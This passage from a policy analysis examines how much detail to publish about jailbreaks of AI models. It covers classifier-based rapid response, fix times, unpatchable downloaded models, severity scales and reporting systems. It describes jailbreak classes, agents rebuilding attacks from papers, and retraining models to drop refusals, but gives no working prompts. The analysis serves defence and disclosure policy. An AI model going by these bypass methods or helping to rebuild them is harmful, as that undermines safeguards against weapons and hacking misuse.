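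Retraining a classifier that screens incoming messages worked best. With one example of each strategy to work from, this cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for modified versions that were not in the training data. An attack that had worked on half of requests would then work on 0.2% of them, or 3.2% if it was a modified version. Without the generated examples, the average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all of them. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

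The 93.6% figure is more relevant to rebuilding, because someone working from a description will write a different prompt from the original. But the researchers chose the modified versions in advance, and a real attacker can keep changing the prompt until it works. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who understand the defence may be able to design attacks that evade it, and note that people had publicly broken several other defences within hours of their release.

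The study also measured how few examples a defence needs, not how many hours a developer needs. In practice, a developer must also notice the attack, test the fix and deploy it. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, and used an automated judge to decide which attacks had succeeded. They expected rapid response to work best when an attacker must use the jailbreak many times to do serious harm.

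### Documented fix times

Developers seldom publish the dates needed to calculate a fix time, and the few cases from 2025 and 2026 give only limits.

| Case | When the developer knew | What happened | Fix time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 bypass | Between June 12 and 14, 2026, at the latest | Fable 5 returned with a new classifier on July 1 | Probably no more than 17 to 19 days |
| Boundary point attack on Anthropic's classifiers | By February 2026 | A paper from May 2026 reports that it still evaded them | Unknown |
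| Universal jailbreak reported to xAI | October 2025 | Only an automated reply by August 2026 | Unknown; more than nine months without a proper reply |

The Fable 5 figure is an upper limit because Anthropic may have finished the classifier while it was still waiting for the US government to lift its export controls. The model was offline, so the company could work on the fix without the pressure of an attack in progress. A developer that kept its model running might move faster, or might release a less careful fix.

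The boundary point attack suggests that developers can't always stop an attack soon after learning about it. In the Anthropic study, it evaded the company's classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model. The researchers may have run that test some time before May. They also scored each exchange separately, so the result doesn't rule out a different kind of fix, such as monitoring an account for the many attempts the attack requires.

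Barton-Cooper's report to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, but the two found no place there to describe a method and no confirmation that anyone had received the report. A company that doesn't reply may still have acted, but the discoverer can't tell whether publishing even a description is safe.

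Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of attacks after a few examples. Results from Peng and colleagues support this view for individual classes. Google has a stronger case if the goal is a model that also resists new classes, which no developer has achieved.

Even the 17 to 19 days that the fix for Fable 5 took is much longer than the half hour agents needed to rebuild a typical attack from a full paper. When a fix takes that long and others can rebuild the attack within a day, warning the developer before publication matters more than withholding the recipe.

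### Models that nobody can fix

Published attacks stay useful against downloaded models because developers cannot patch copies that people already have. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the persuasion attack in 2026, more than two years after its publication, it worked on 22% of requests to Llama 2 7B, 36% of requests to Qwen3 8B and all 50 requests to Vicuna 7B.

An attacker with a downloaded model may not need a jailbreak. Souly and colleagues used Dolphin, a version of the downloadable model Mixtral that was retrained not to refuse. Nikolić and colleagues found that retraining a model to answer forbidden questions largely preserved its accuracy, unlike several of the jailbreaks. Withholding a recipe therefore does little to stop anyone who can retrain a downloadable model or download a retrained version. It does more to stop people who can use such a model only through a company's service.

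The company running that service can add its own protection. Peng and colleagues used a classifier to screen messages before they reached the model, and two of the three models they defended were downloadable.

### What defenders lose when recipes stay secret

All the defences in *Rapid Response* started from at least one working example. A defender who has only a description must first rebuild the attack to get one. If the description is too vague for an attacker to use, it will often be too vague for a defender as well. Defenders have some advantages, though. For example, they can test thousands of attempts on their own system without losing an account.

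The discoverer can avoid most of this problem by sending the recipe privately to the developer. But if a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the discoverer has to report it to each company, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the confidentiality agreements in existing reward programmes don't clearly allow this. They want companies to share examples routinely through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Forum has already arranged an agreement for this purpose.

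That would still leave out many smaller companies that run downloadable models. They may need examples more than large developers, because they have fewer people to find attacks themselves. Sending the recipe to all of them would make a leak much more likely, and a single leak would save attackers the work of rebuilding the attack.

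## How much detail researchers and developers now publish

Jailbreak researchers have no common rule for how much to publish. Recent releases range from a few sentences to working code, and each choice implies an assumption about how easily readers could rebuild the attack.

| Release | What the public gets | Level | What the choice assumes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Foundry | Code, with a warning about misuse | 5 | Attackers gain little from the code, or defenders gain more | Agents rebuilt simple attacks well without code, but code added up to 49 points to complex ones |
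| Boundary point attack | The mechanism and much of the method | 3 to 4 | The missing parts take a lot of work to replace | A rebuild took several weeks, even with help |
| Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak | The kinds of technique and the results by model | 2 to 3 | Readers can't easily work out how the parts fit together | No known rebuild, but Pliny found a similar attack independently |
| 0DIN's summaries | A few sentences on each attack | 2 to 3 | The exact wording matters, or the attack is too minor to worry about | Apparently untested |

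The release of Jailbreak Foundry, a public tool that turns papers into working attacks, also makes it less useful for other researchers to withhold their code when they publish a full method.

0DIN, the programme that pays for jailbreaks, withholds the most. Each entry in its *Public Disclosures* has a short account of the technique, a severity rating and the attack's highest score. Ten of these entries are rated "Low", although their highest scores run from 73 to 100. Several describe a single way of framing a request, so a reader who understands the summary already has most of the method, as with the past-tense attack.

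0DIN is also well placed to test its own rule, because it has the original prompts and, as Hall explains, reruns past jailbreaks on new models. If it gave agents only the public summaries and ran the attacks they built alongside the originals, it would learn how much protection withholding the prompts provides.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Developers have begun to grade jailbreaks, which could help researchers decide how carefully to handle each one. In early July 2026, after the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which covers only hacking. It runs from CJS-0, "Informational", to CJS-4, "Critical", and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the last. An assessor grades a jailbreak by adding up its scores on four axes.

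| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack or target it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to turn the recipe into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
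| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle level of discoverability for techniques that testers can find with standard effort. It also gives two of Anthropic's example ratings, CJS-4 for a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many hacking tasks and CJS-0 for a harmless demonstration taken from common tutorials.

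If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessor stops there and rates it CJS-0, however much anyone has published about it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The Fable 5 bypass might also score zero, since Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit.

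For other jailbreaks, the total sets the minimum level. Assessors can assign a higher one, for example when the developer has no quick fix or when attackers could combine the jailbreak with another that has not been fixed.

### Scoring an attack known only from a description

The score for ease of weaponization excludes the work of rebuilding an attack, because it covers only what happens after the attacker has the recipe. That work therefore has to count toward discoverability, which covers how the attacker obtains the technique. But Anthropic doesn't explain in its definitions how to score an attack when its class is public but its prompts are secret.

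An assessor could reasonably give the attack any score on the axis. It gets full marks if "the technique" means the attack class, which is already public, and zero if it means the prompts, which a trusted reporter is keeping confidential. An assessor could also consider how hard the attack is to rebuild, and choose the middle level if a competent tester could do it with ordinary effort. This last reading fits best because the axis's stated purpose is to measure how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

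The choice matters because attacks disclosed in similar detail can differ greatly in how hard they are to rebuild. The poetry researchers and UK AISI both explained how their attacks worked and withheld the attack text, but the poetry attack might take minutes to rebuild, while the boundary point attack took weeks. If the scale applied to both, they would belong near opposite ends of the discoverability axis.

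Giving every confidential attack a zero also ignores the chance that someone else will discover it independently. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak within six hours when they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Against Fable 5, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. UK AISI's testers are unusually skilled, so most attackers would take longer. But if another expert team could find an attack in an afternoon, it is not very hard to obtain, even if its discoverer keeps it secret.

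Anthropic could fill the gap by scoring discoverability from the most detailed public description. Testers would try to rebuild the attack from that description alone, and the assessor would record how long they took and how many failed. The score would need updating whenever somebody published more detail, much as the capability score in the Log4Shell example changes when other tools catch up. FAR.AI already uses a similar measure, expressed in money, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes.

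Another gap is that Anthropic's breadth axis counts hacking tasks, not models or companies, so a jailbreak that works on one developer's model could get the same score as one that works on ten developers' models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* does count affected models and vendors, which it calls "blast radius". This matters for disclosure because a fix by one developer may leave the other nine exposed when the description is published.

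A broader industry scale may replace Anthropic's draft. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a scale that grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* doubts that outsiders will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it judges. Its author isn't neutral, having helped found a competing project at OWASP, a non-profit that sets software security standards, and suggests doing the work there. The article's criticism of severity scores in general is harder to dismiss. CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Security teams now also use EPSS, which estimates the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. A jailbreak version of EPSS would need records of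 who rebuilt which attack and when, which hardly anyone seems to keep.

### The Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposals

Nobody can grade or fix a jailbreak that its discoverer can't report. In their August 2026 essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report one. For jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must first be accepted into a reward programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the submission against criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Some researchers prefer to post their findings on social media.

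Anthropic's terms for hacking jailbreaks are different. Its newer programme for Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement. Researchers can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same attack to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure that followed the Fable 5 suspension, and want the same terms for other kinds of jailbreak.

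They also suggest that some developers may ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, since a written record of a danger could help prove negligence. This is plausible, but they give no example of a company ignoring a report for that reason.

They want developers to make four changes now:

- narrow the agreements, so that researchers can warn governments and other affected developers, and can eventually publish a high-level account;
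- publish the criteria for grading jailbreaks, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert;
- accept reports all year, for every serious type of harm;
- share jailbreak data and defences with one another regularly.

In the longer term, an independent clearing house would receive reports and grade them. It would warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. Afterwards it would help researchers publish and pay them with money from the developers.

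Almost all of these practices would work even if anyone could rebuild an attack from a one-sentence description. Private reports and simultaneous warnings give the public nothing to rebuild from, and published grading criteria need not describe any particular attack. Only the rule on high-level descriptions of attacks requires those descriptions to be safe, and how much that matters depends on what triggers publication.

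Barton-Cooper and Gleave would allow publication after a fix or after a set period. After a fix, a rebuilt attack should fail on the repaired model, provided that the fix also stops reworded versions. If the period runs out first, the model is still vulnerable and the missing prompts are the only protection. Suppose that the period is 90 days, the fix takes 120 and a rebuild takes two:

exposure = 120 − 90 − 2 = 28 days

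Publishing the recipe on day 90 would have left 30 days of exposure instead of 28, so withholding it shortens the exposure by two days. The delay shortens it by 90 days, because publishing the same description on day 0 would have left 118 days. Withholding the recipe would matter much more for an attack that takes 60 days to rebuild, because the fix would arrive before anyone had rebuilt it.

The set period is most likely to run out when a developer responds slowly or not at all, as Barton-Cooper experienced with SpaceXAI. The proposal therefore relies most on descriptions being safe when the developer is least prepared. But without a deadline, that developer could keep the problem secret indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that software researchers traditionally accepted an embargo of a few months and could privately warn other affected parties during it.

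Their proposal also leaves "at a high level" undefined. Barton-Cooper's own redacted account would probably qualify, but so might a much fuller explanation of the mechanism. The rule needs to specify whose fix counts, because if a jailbreak works on three companies' models, a description published after the first company's fix still exposes the other two.

Both authors stand to benefit from looser rules, because Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models. That doesn't affect their account of the programmes' terms, which they quote directly.

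### FLARE-AI and clearing houses

A first version of the reporting system they want already exists. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and then built a tool to connect them. Eight of the 12 coordinate with other organisations, and nine allow public disclosure. The second figure can be consistent with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about secrecy, because the survey includes incident databases and general security programmes, whereas the strictest agreements belong to invitation-only programmes for jailbreaks.

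The survey also found that only two of the forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to. Other recipients may therefore not learn that outsiders already have a description they could use to rebuild the attack, although this should affect how urgently the recipients act.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in flaw-report forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more, which discourages people from reporting a flaw to everyone it affects. FLARE-AI lets a researcher write one report and choose who receives it, including several developers at once. It requires only six answers and doesn't store reports centrally. When it launched as a demonstration on July 1, 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

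CERT/CC plans to bring FLARE-AI reports into its existing process for software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC could then issue catalogue numbers and public notes to warn users of affected products. A public note is an abstract description, so CERT/CC would still have to decide how much to reveal. As a coordinator, it is better placed than a lone researcher to decide this because it can ask every affected developer whether a fix is ready.

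An earlier proposal, Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, would have made more information public. It describes a "Disclosure Coordination Center", a kind of public clearing house for known flaws and developers' work on them, alongside legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. If a public list included unfixed jailbreaks, its safety would depend heavily on how hard it was to rebuild the attacks from their descriptions. Even a private list would carry risk, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by leaving each report with the person who wrote it, but the organisations that receive reports must still store them.

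### Four policies and their main objections

Full publication lets anyone check the claim and test their own system, including small companies that researchers wouldn't think to contact. It also gives defenders the working examples they need to train a classifier. If agents can rebuild an attack in half an hour, withholding the instructions may mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules. Anthropic similarly argues that defenders gain more than attackers from public reports of software flaws. But it acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build exploits from those reports, so it blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically.

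The main objection to publishing a recipe is that it also reaches people who could never have rebuilt the attack from a description. They may greatly outnumber those who could, especially when the attack is complex.

Publishing only a short description of a jailbreak's class can warn users, regulators and every developer on the same day, without giving unskilled attackers something to paste. It also lets researchers take public credit, which gives them a reason to cooperate with developers. The slow rebuild of the boundary point attack is the best evidence for this policy.

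When an attack is simple, attackers may need only the published description. Withholding the rest can also keep other researchers from verifying the result, as critics of the poetry study complained, and defenders must rebuild the attack before they can test against it. Descriptions are also seldom published alone. The ROCA announcement, for example, came with a testing tool that revealed more about the flaw.

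**Waiting for a fix** is the only one of the four policies that works no matter how quickly outsiders can rebuild an attack, because they learn nothing about the attack until it has been fixed. It suits a hosted model whose developer responds promptly.

If researchers withhold details until a jailbreak is fixed, the fix may never come, especially for models people have already downloaded. Meanwhile, users don't know about the danger, and neither do other developers unless someone warns them privately. Withholding details also doesn't stop others from discovering the jailbreak on their own. A publication deadline prevents endless delay, but if it passes before the fix, safety again depends on how hard it is to turn the description into a working attack.

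One option is to share the details only with vetted parties, so that developers get the actual prompts and trusted reviewers can check the results, but the public doesn't get instructions for the attack. Many of the arrangements for this already exist. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement between its members in March 2025, and its *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the things members may share. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to take part in a new federal clearing house for software vulnerabilities.

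Deciding whom to include is difficult. A short list leaves out smaller companies and the independent researchers who might find mistakes in the original work, while a long one makes a leak more likely. Competitors may also be reluctant to share, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to one another. Some developers may share privately, but the public can't tell how much they share or whether a warning reached every developer that needed it.
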